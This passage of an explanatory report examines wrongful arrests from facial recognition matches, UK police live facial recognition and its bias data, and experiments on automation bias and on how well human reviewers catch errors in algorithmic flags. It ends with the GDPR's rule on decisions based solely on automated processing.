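At least four people considered the identification before the arrest: the examiner, the detective, the contractor and the magistrate. But at every stage it rested on Williams's resemblance to a blurred figure in one video. The software had searched a huge number of faces for one that looked like the man in the video, and the detective then asked the contractor which of six faces looked like that man. An innocent person whom the software has selected for his resemblance to the thief is likely to stand out in a line-up for the same reason.

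An invented example shows how much a suspect's resemblance to the culprit can weaken a line-up identification. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 60 percent of the time. If she picks an innocent suspect whom detectives found through other evidence 5 percent of the time, her choice multiplies the odds of guilt by 12. If she picks an innocent lookalike 50 percent of the time, her choice multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Her choice would raise a suspect's chance of being guilty from 10 percent to 57 percent in the first case, but only to 12 percent in the second. A true eyewitness would have the same difficulty with a lookalike, though she might remember details that the camera had missed.

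### The 2024 settlement

Detroit settled the lawsuit in June 2024 and paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The city did not admit liability, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024), but it agreed to adopt and enforce a new police directive.

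Under the new rules, officers can't arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result or a witness's choice from a line-up held directly after a search, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facial Recognition Use Limited by Detroit Cops Due to Settlement* (2024). They also can't hold a line-up based only on a facial recognition lead, but must first have independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime. This addresses the fault in the Williams case, since the contractor's choice would no longer count as that evidence.

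ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the agreement's other terms. Detroit must train its officers in the risks of facial recognition, including its higher error rate on people of color. It must also audit every case since 2017 in which police used the technology to get an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years, until mid-2028.

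Williams and the ACLU got only part of what they wanted from the settlement, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Williams told reporters he would have preferred that the police not use the technology at all. Police searches have fallen by 91 percent since 2023, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's international incident database, *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). The summary also lists three wrongful arrests in the city. The settlement can't explain the whole fall, because the fall is measured from the year before the settlement, and fewer searches do not make each search more reliable.

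### The known wrongful arrests

Clare Garvie of the Policing Project gave the figure of at least 16 wrongful arrests, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* in September 2026. The Washington Post had counted eight in January 2025, according to another AI-generated summary, OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists at least 14 people, including an ACLU client. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counts Robert Dillon, who sued in 2026, as the fifteenth case.

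The true number is probably higher, because US police often don't have to disclose that they used the technology. Nate Freed-Wessler of the ACLU says officers sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about it. Suspects who never learn of the search can't identify it as a cause of their arrest. The 16 cases also don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches US police run.

Most of the people wrongly arrested have been Black. Nine of the first ten known cases involved Black people, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. The ACLU attributes the pattern to biased algorithms. Most algorithms have shown some bias in US government tests, although the best now show very small differences between groups. Dillon is white, and a less biased algorithm would not have made up for the checks that detectives skipped.

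### Angela Lipps

The case of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, involved more than one mistake. In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. West Fargo police ran a photo from one of the cards through Clearview AI, a commercial service, which returned a social media photo of Lipps as a possible match.

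Fargo's police wrongly believed that the software had also analyzed the banks' security footage, according to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), a Hungarian account of an ABC News report. The then police chief later pointed out that a person whose photo is on a fake card has not necessarily used it, so even a correct match would have shown only whose face was on the card. To connect Lipps to the thefts, someone had to compare her with the woman in the footage.

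According to Lipps's lawsuit, Detective Lucas Heck skipped or disregarded several basic checks:

| Check | What it would have found, according to Lipps |
|---|---|
| Alibi | Her financial records placed her in Tennessee during the thefts |
| Location | She lived about 1,200 miles away and had never been to North Dakota |
| Appearance | Her build and features differed from the thief's, and she had a neck tattoo that the thief lacked |
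| Witnesses | Nobody at the banks had identified her |

According to the lawsuit, West Fargo's police saw the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Only the neighboring department acted on it. Human review can stop this kind of error when the reviewer treats a match as a reason to look for evidence.

US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on July 14, 2025, while she was looking after a neighbor's children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, and she says nobody interviewed her in that time. Prosecutors dropped all charges on December 24, after she and her lawyer produced bank records. By then she had lost her home, her car and her belongings. She also says she had to go without her medication and dentures in custody, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

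Lipps is seeking $10 million. Fargo acknowledged errors at a press conference in March 2026 but denies breaking the law. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city and Heck say investigators also used other methods, and deny that Heck presented the match as a positive identification. Fargo admits that its police had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition. Other agencies ran the searches, so officers had to interpret the results without knowing how the software worked or which picture it had analyzed.

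### A ruling on probable cause

A similar case in Kentucky led to one of the clearest rulings so far on what a facial recognition match can justify. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious check at a bank in Florence, and the bank's cameras recorded his face. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still through the software and got two results, a police mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under a different name. He concluded that both showed the suspect.

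According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, images in the court file show Osorio and the suspect as Black men with facial hair who differ in head shape, hairstyle, features and complexion. Kilmer swore in the criminal complaint that he had found the mugshot with "investigative tools" and that it matched the video. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped the case in May because Osorio had been at work in Nebraska when the suspect presented the check.

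In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective, Kilmer. He wrote that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage of the case. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

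The court had to assume at this early stage that Osorio's allegations are true, and its ruling does not bind the North Dakota court that will hear Lipps's case. The ruling also leaves open how much corroboration is enough. Kilmer compared the mugshot with the video, but if that counted as corroboration, an officer could satisfy the rule by looking again at the resemblance the software had already found. Florence's policy, which Kilmer allegedly ignored, required further investigation before a match could support an arrest.

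### Live recognition in Britain

British police have expanded live facial recognition quickly. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and made 962 arrests, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The force recorded ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Officers spoke briefly to six of the ten people and did not stop the other four, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*.

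The Met reports this as a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent, dividing false alerts by faces scanned. Like any false positive rate, it doesn't measure the share of alerts that were correct. If every arrest followed a correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, so at most about 1 percent were false. That is still a very good result, but it is thousands of times higher than the published rate.

In the British Transport Police's 2026 trial at London stations, cameras scanned over half a million faces and produced one alert, which was wrong, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). The false alert rate was therefore less than 1 in 500,000 as a share of faces scanned, but 100% as a share of alerts.

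| | Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | British Transport Police trial, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | Over 3 million | Over 500,000 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.0003% | 0.0002% |
| False alerts as a share of all alerts | About 1% at most | 100% |

The station trial was the more accurate of the two by the Met's chosen measure. Its only alert was false, which Big Brother Watch called a "100% fail rate". The trial's main failing was that it found nobody on the watchlist.

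The Met's count of "false alerts" also leaves out some wrongful flags, because an alert is counted as correct if it names the right person, even if that person has done nothing wrong. In the first four deployments in the Met's 2026 record, the software produced 33 alerts, none of them recorded as false. Officers made 15 arrests and took no action in 14 cases. At that summer's Notting Hill Carnival, police identified 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Police had a reason to stop and check the others, but could not establish that they had broken any rule.

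Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024–25 were for Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met said the imbalance was not statistically significant in such a small sample, but that depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, at least eight of ten false alerts from an unbiased system would be for Black people about 5 percent of the time, compared with about 0.3 percent if a third were.

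### Shaun Thompson's challenge

In February 2024, a live facial recognition system near London Bridge station matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. The brother was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the judgment in the lawsuit that followed, records that officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

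Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued the Met. During the case, the Met rewrote its policy and paid Thompson to settle his original claim. The High Court still had to decide whether the new policy gave officers so much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for that it violated the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. Local Government Lawyer reports that the court rejected the challenge on all three rights in April 2026.

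The Met said the court had recognized its "clear, precise and effective safeguards". But the judges stressed that they were not assessing the merits of live facial recognition, and the claimants had not argued that its use was disproportionate. Page (2026) concludes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Big Brother Watch has backed an attempt to appeal.

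### Bias in the national database search

The strongest British evidence of bias concerns retrospective searches. In December 2025 the government published the National Physical Laboratory's (NPL) tests of the software that police forces used to search the Police National Database. The tests measured the *false positive identification rate*, the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that still return a match. Quinn gives the results by ethnic group in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*.

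| Person searched for | False positive identification rate | Wrong results per 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |

The rate for Black people was more than 130 times the rate for white people. These rates depend on the threshold, which police had a say in choosing. Liberty Investigates and the Guardian found that officials had known of the bias for over a year. Police forces had successfully argued against a measure to reduce it, complaining that the measure produced fewer potential suspects. Many of the extra suspects produced by a lower threshold are innocent, and in this system those innocent people were disproportionately Black or Asian.

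The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only that November. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said the technology had an "in-built bias", according to their association, the APCC.

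In January 2026 a retrospective facial recognition search wrongly linked Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, to a burglary in Milton Keynes. Police handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that Thames Valley Police told him in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed. The force also said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest, but this check did not catch the error.

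### How well people compare faces

People are worse at matching strangers' faces than at recognizing faces they know. White, Kemp, Jenkins and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people who were there in person. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photos that showed somebody else. On other matching tasks they did no better than students or the general public, and officers with long experience were no more accurate than new ones. Some individuals were very good, so choosing reviewers who are good at face matching may help more than giving existing reviewers practice.

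Candidate lists are even harder, because the software has already removed everyone who looks clearly different. White, Dunn, Schmid and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using lists from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work performed no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better but still made many mistakes.

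Reviewers also tend to move toward a verdict they have already seen. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to rate how likely it was that two photos showed the same person. Some volunteers first saw a "same" or "different" label, supposedly from a computer or another person. The labels shifted their ratings by about one step on the scale, regardless of the supposed source. The volunteers were no worse at telling faces apart, but they needed less resemblance to accept a pair labeled "same".

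This is a form of automation bias, and it is relevant to cases like Choudhury's because an officer reviewing a match already knows that the software selected it. The volunteers were not police officers and nobody's liberty was at stake, so the effect could be larger or smaller in an investigation. A police force could reduce this bias by giving a second examiner several pairs of faces, including some the software had rejected, without saying which pair it had matched. Even a perfect visual comparison could not establish where the person was at the time of the crime.

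### The police case

The Met's main argument is that live facial recognition finds people who would otherwise walk past officers. Between the start of 2024 and April 2026, the force made more than 2,100 arrests using the technology, and over 1,400 of those arrested were charged or cautioned, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. About a quarter of the arrests were for violence against women and girls. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, 214 alerts led to 121 of the operation's 636 arrests, according to Arab48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026). Officers might have found some of these people by other means, but they are unlikely to have been able to memorize thousands of faces and recognize them in a carnival crowd.

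The evidence that the cameras reduce crime is weaker. Police in Croydon, south London, mounted cameras on street furniture for six months. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. The Met reported that crime in the area fell 10.5 percent compared with the previous year. Without a comparison to a similar area that had no cameras, it is unclear how much of the fall they caused.

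The Met can also reasonably argue that its safeguards limit mistakes. It typically sets the threshold at 0.64, and NPL testing found that the software performed similarly across ethnic groups and between men and women at that setting. The system deletes the biometric data of people who don't match, and officers review every alert before acting. They can also ask the person for a name and identification on the spot, which a detective with a candidate list cannot do. The low number of false alerts suggests that these safeguards work, though the Met's figures can't include wanted people the cameras missed.

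Other forces report similar accuracy. Greater Manchester Police says it has misidentified one person in over a million scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*. The data protection regulator audited five forces and reported in August 2026 that they complied with the law better in live recognition than in retrospective searches. It rated Greater Manchester's assurance for retrospective searches as "limited", partly because the force had no policy for using the national database.

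In November 2026 the government announced a law that would require police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people may be in the area. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says police technologies will need independent testing for bias, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using them. A replacement for the biased database software will be available to forces in 2027, and the government says testing found the new software accurate and unbiased. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition, which will make it hard to judge whether the new rules work.

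Two weeks after that announcement, about 100 Met officers began a six-month trial of a phone app that compares a person's face with around one million custody images, according to LBC's *Facial recognition tech now on police phones*. Officers may scan people they suspect of an offence or consider a risk to themselves or others, and will not ask for consent. The Met says the app can identify someone in 25 seconds instead of several hours, which could spare an innocent person a long wait. But the database is about 60 times as large as a live watchlist, so at the same threshold each scan would produce about 60 times as many false matches.

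## What experiments and field data show about human reviewers

When a police officer or benefits official approves a flag, usually nobody knows at the time whether it is correct. Researchers therefore plant errors in a system's output and count how many people catch them, or study real errors that came to light later. Human reviewers do better in these studies than the cases in Michigan or Fargo would imply, but the results also suggest that simply telling staff to check the output achieves little.

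### Planted errors in a flight simulator

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from aviation. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleague Mark Burdick published an experiment comparing cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of this kind. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, describes the experiment in detail.

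In an experiment by Skitka's team, eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

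Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Missing an unannounced event is an *omission error*, and following a wrong instruction is a *commission error*.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
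| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3 percent. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall, because it helped them with the ordinary events, which were far more numerous.

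If the students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping once it was wrong on about 20 percent of events. Many of the systems described earlier produced a much higher share of wrongful flags. People would probably follow such a poor aid less often. But the experiment counted every mistake equally, and wrongly stopping a family's income can do far more harm than briefly delaying a check.

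The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who felt it relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Those who thought it often gave wrong instructions followed fewer (−0.44), although Skitka's text and table give opposite directions for this second relationship. Causation could run either way, since people who checked the gauges would also have noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

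These were students earning course credit, with a joystick to handle and about ten seconds to respond to a gauge. But professional pilots have also followed false warnings. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the computer falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

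In another simulator experiment with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. An official's written reasons for approving a flag may therefore be poor evidence of what the official checked, even if the official is honest.

Everyone in Skitka's simulator experiment could have caught every error by looking at the accurate gauges in front of them, but HMRC's benefits staff had little to check the travel records against.

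### Advice that matches what people already think

Other experiments have tested whether people defer more to a computer than to a human adviser. In one, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second.

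This result is compatible with Skitka's because the two experiments made different comparisons. Skitka's students with the aid did worse on the planted errors than students with no adviser, while the teacher experiment compared two kinds of adviser. Bad advice may mislead people whoever gives it, as the labels did in the face-matching experiment. Whether an official would have trusted a human colleague just as much makes little difference to a person wrongly flagged.

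A follow-up experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, too appeared with both the algorithm and the human expert.

Dutch police officers showed a related tendency in the experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’*, which used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgment. That judgment need not be prejudiced and may well be better than the system's, but an officer who accepts only advice she already agrees with will not catch an error that both she and the system have made.

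How many errors a reviewer catches depends partly on how much her mistakes overlap with the system's. Suppose a system wrongly flags 1,000 people, and the reviewer suspects 20 percent of innocent people in general. If her suspicions are unrelated to what the system looks for, she will approve about 200 of the flags. But if developers trained the system on her office's past decisions, its errors may be concentrated among the kinds of people she distrusts. If she suspects 60 percent of the people it wrongly flags, she will approve 600 of the flags while working just as carefully.

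### Allegheny County's faulty risk scores

The strongest field evidence in favor of human reviewers comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a risk-scoring model fitted to referrals from April 2010 to July 2014.

For each child, the tool estimates the probability that the authorities will remove the child from home after an investigation and the probability that somebody will report the child again. It converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the call worker the highest score for any child in the case. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

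The county later discovered that the tool had calculated some scores from wrong data because its database queries had returned zeros for information that was on file. The county disclosed the fault, which gave researchers a rare chance to see how workers respond to wrong scores in real cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with recalculated ones. Most were the same or close, but some errors were large enough to put a case on the wrong side of the "mandatory" threshold.

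De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to go against it. For example, if two cases both displayed a score of 19 but the recalculated scores were 19 and 11, workers would be less likely to investigate the second.

The workers could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. If the tool had counted part of a family's history as zero, a worker might have seen the real history in the file. Skitka's students also had a second source of information to compare with the system's output, but the workers made better use of theirs. The workers were also experienced and presumably had more than ten seconds to decide.

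The workers were making real decisions about families and did not know that anyone would study their response to faulty scores. But the recalculated score was only a better version of the tool's own estimate, so a worker who went against the displayed score was not necessarily right about the child. The researchers also point out that risk is only one factor in deciding whether to investigate. A worker may trust a high score and still decline to investigate because another investigation has just ended.

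The errors came from a database that returned zeros and had little to do with what call workers believed about families, so the workers were well placed to notice them. They might have been much worse at spotting an error that the tool had learned from their own office's past decisions. The result is good evidence that reviewers can catch technical faults, but weaker evidence that they can catch the biases discussed in the Dutch and British cases.

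De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked whether racial and socioeconomic disparities changed after the tool was introduced. At the level of detail they could examine, they found no significant increase or decrease.

### Judges and risk scores

Reformers expected that giving judges risk scores for bail decisions would produce a large and lasting drop in the number of people jailed before trial. Studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found either no drop or a much smaller one, largely because judges varied so much in how often they followed the scores.

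In one of these studies, the gap between jailing rates for Black and white defendants grew after the scores were introduced. Judges in counties with a higher share of white residents followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. These overrides would count as evidence of active human review, although they made the outcome less equal.

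De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe research on sentencing in Maryland, where human error had made some recommended sentences too long or too short. For violent offenses, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and tended to discount those that were mistakenly high.

The Maryland judges had a person in front of them and could choose a sentence that seemed fair. Officials who review flags often have only a file, but they may also lean towards leniency if they have discretion. Michigan's contractor recommended automation partly to overcome such leniency among staff, though that leniency might have protected thousands of people.

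### Why a low override rate does not prove rubber-stamping

Researchers in Allegheny County could compare how workers treated correct and incorrect scores. Most authorities report at most an overall override rate, which combines the reviewers' care with the quality of the flags. Let *p* be the system's precision, *a* the share of correct flags that reviewers mistakenly reject, and *c* the share of wrongful flags that they catch. Then

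override rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

An authority that knows only the override rate cannot work out *c*, the figure that matters most to an innocent person. In the invented example below, two offices each handle 1,000 flags, and reviewers in both mistakenly reject 1 percent of correct flags. The first office has an accurate system and reviewers who catch 90 percent of wrongful flags. The second has a poor system and reviewers who catch only 8 percent.

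| | Accurate system, careful reviewers | Poor system, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 970 | 600 |
| Wrongful flags | 30 | 400 |
| Wrongful flags rejected | 27 | 32 |
| Correct flags rejected | 10 | 6 |
| Override rate | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Innocent people acted against | 3 | 368 |

The two offices would publish almost the same figure. Someone might reasonably suspect rubber-stamping in both, but would be right about only one.

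A low override rate is more informative when there is independent evidence about the flags. HMRC's staff, for example, suspended payments in every inquiry, although most of the families turned out to be eligible. Even then, the rate doesn't show why reviewers missed the wrongful flags. It would help to know how long they spent on each case, whether they asked for more evidence, and whether two reviewers given the same file reached the same decision.

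Automation bias may also be harder to detect in good systems. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that people rely on a system less when they see it make mistakes. Queensland's reviewers, who rejected 96 percent of the cameras' flags, constantly saw that a flag could be wrong. A reviewer who sees one wrongful flag a month has far less reason to stay alert. Better software can therefore produce fewer wrongful flags while making reviewers more likely to approve each one that remains.

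People can also rely on a system too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the person. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have found automation bias mostly in tasks with an answer knowable at the time, such as whether an engine is on fire, and algorithm aversion mostly in predictions of what people will do. By this distinction, checking whether a claimant lives abroad is closer to the tasks where researchers found automation bias, while judging a child's future safety is closer to those where they found aversion.

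### Instructions, training and a second reviewer

Skitka's second experiment tested an obvious remedy, telling reviewers to check the output, with 144 students who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. She told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they had to. A third group also had to verify them, but first learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

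| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 | 64% |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 | 55% |
| Taught about automation bias and told to verify | 2.59 | 43% |

Only the training about automation bias made a statistically clear difference, but this group still followed more than two in five wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as the others. Skitka's experiment also didn't test how long the benefit lasts, because the students flew straight after their training. The benefit may be much smaller for an official who took a course two years ago.

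The on-screen reminder and the second person had no measurable effect, but with 48 solo participants and 48 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of half an error out of six. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a second reviewer is a strong safeguard. Skitka cites earlier research in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone, probably because each person relied on the others.

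How an authority arranges the second review probably matters. In Skitka's study, co-pilots watched the same screen at the same time as the pilots and also had to solve multiplication problems. In Queensland, separate staff at the Revenue Office examined the images after the contractor had, and rejected another 17 percent. A second review may work better when the reviewers decide independently, without knowing what the first reviewer concluded.

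Holding people accountable has had mixed results. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which it reduced automation bias. But when Mosier and colleagues made professional pilots accountable for their performance, they found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. That finding came from a later analysis of the data, so it may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel responsible. If feeling responsible does help, adding a signature box to a form probably isn't enough to create that feeling.

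### Explanations

Many proposals would have the system explain each flag to the reviewer. In the Dutch police experiment, explanations had no effect on the officers' trust in the recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of Facebook's News Feed, in which explanations helped users understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct. Other research they review found that explanations can mislead people.

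An explanation seems most likely to help when it includes a fact the reviewer can check. An official could confirm "The employer reported wages for these two weeks" with a telephone call, whereas "High risk because of income and household type" describes the model and gives the official no way to tell whether this particular claim is wrong. Even if explanations do little for reviewers, they can be worth requiring for people who appeal.

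### Hidden scores and deciding first

DWP and the Dutch benefits office both hid the risk score from reviewers. Their published studies compared flagged claims with other claims, and reviewers saw no scores in either group, so the results can't show whether hiding the score improved decisions. An authority could test this by showing the score to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and having another team investigate a sample of cases from both groups of reviewers.

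Reviewers could also record their own view of a case before they see the system's output. This would show whether the output changed their minds, which an override rate can't. It should also help with automation bias, but it would do little about selective adherence. The Dutch officers followed the system mainly when it confirmed what they thought, and writing down their view first could make them more attached to it.

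Both methods work best if reviewers also receive some unflagged cases, as they do at DWP. This takes staff time, and some people nobody suspected face an extra check.

### Planted test cases

An authority can also use the researchers' method of mixing cases with known answers into the ordinary work. Skitka planted 12 errors among 100 events. A benefits agency could use old cases in which investigators had established the facts beyond doubt, with the names and dates changed.

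Planted cases make it much easier to measure how many wrongful flags reviewers catch. In the first invented office above, only 3 percent of flags were wrongful, so reviewers would have to process nearly 1,700 ordinary flags to see 50 wrongful ones, and nobody would know which ones they were. If the office planted 50 wrongful flags and its reviewers caught 40, it could estimate that they catch between about 67 and 89 percent of wrongful flags of that kind. That estimate is precise enough to distinguish its reviewers from those in the second office, who caught 8 percent.

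The authority would need to plant correct flags too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It would also need to include hard cases, because a test with only obvious errors could make reviewers look excellent even if they kept missing subtle ones.

Such tests might also keep reviewers alert by showing them that the system makes mistakes. But research on algorithm aversion suggests that if reviewers see many more errors than the system really makes, they may start rejecting correct flags.

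### Lower caseloads

Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues indicates that people may rely more on a system when tasks are complex or time is short. In the experiment described in the International AI Safety Report, people similarly corrected fewer errors when doing so took more effort. If approving a flag takes one click and rejecting it requires a page of reasons, staff have a motive to approve.

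Giving staff more time for each review is expensive. The agency in this report's first invented example had 6,500 flags to review, which would take about 160 hours at 90 seconds each and more than 1,600 hours at 15 minutes each. An agency that can't afford the extra staff could instead raise the threshold for a flag and have its reviewers examine fewer cases more thoroughly, but it would miss more real errors.

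Extra time helps reviewers most when they can use it to get new evidence, such as the weekly wage figures that Michigan's examiners often lacked.

### Language models and cases that never reach a reviewer

All these remedies require a person to see the case. Authorities that use language models to sort documents or cases may have staff review only the outputs the software marks as doubtful. Staff can then catch an error only if it is in one of those outputs.

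Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested how stable such a rule would be. She had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 parliamentary questions to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight set-ups that an organization might reasonably choose. In some, the model received worked examples or wrote out its reasoning before answering. Human coders had already labeled the questions, so she could compare the model's answers with theirs.

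The set-ups had similar accuracy, between 68.2 and 70.3 percent, but they gave different labels to 24.3 percent of the questions. If the software had been sorting people's cases, the treatment of about one case in four could have depended on the choice of set-up, and the average accuracy would not have shown this.

Yorke then applied a rule that would send any output with a score below 0.99 to a human. The share sent for review ranged from 0.9 percent to 41 percent, or from about 11 of the 1,200 questions to about 490. This was partly because of how she extracted the score, which was the probability of a topic code at one point in the model's output. When the model wrote other text first, that point could come before its final answer, so the score did not always refer to the answer. An agency could easily make the same mistake and report that staff review every low-confidence output when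 they see fewer than one in a hundred of all outputs.

A different rule would send questions to a person when the set-ups disagree. In Yorke's data, this would have sent about 290 questions for review and let through about 910 on which all eight set-ups agreed. Their shared answer differed from the human label on 191 of those 910, or 21 percent, so agreement between versions of the same model is weak evidence that the answer is right.

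The experiment included no reviewers, so it can't show how many of the errors people would have caught. It also concerned the topics of parliamentary questions, which human coders can disagree about too. Newer models may give more consistent answers. An authority could measure the problem in its own system by having staff check a random sample of the outputs its rule lets through.

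## What the law requires of human review

Experiments show that human reviewers miss many of a system's errors, but most laws on government software still rely on human review. Some laws protect people only when no official takes part in the decision. Others require a reviewer and list what the reviewer must be able to do. An authority can usually comply without showing that its reviewers catch wrongful flags.

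### The word "solely" in Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to public authorities as well as companies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's benefit would normally count as such a decision if no human was involved.

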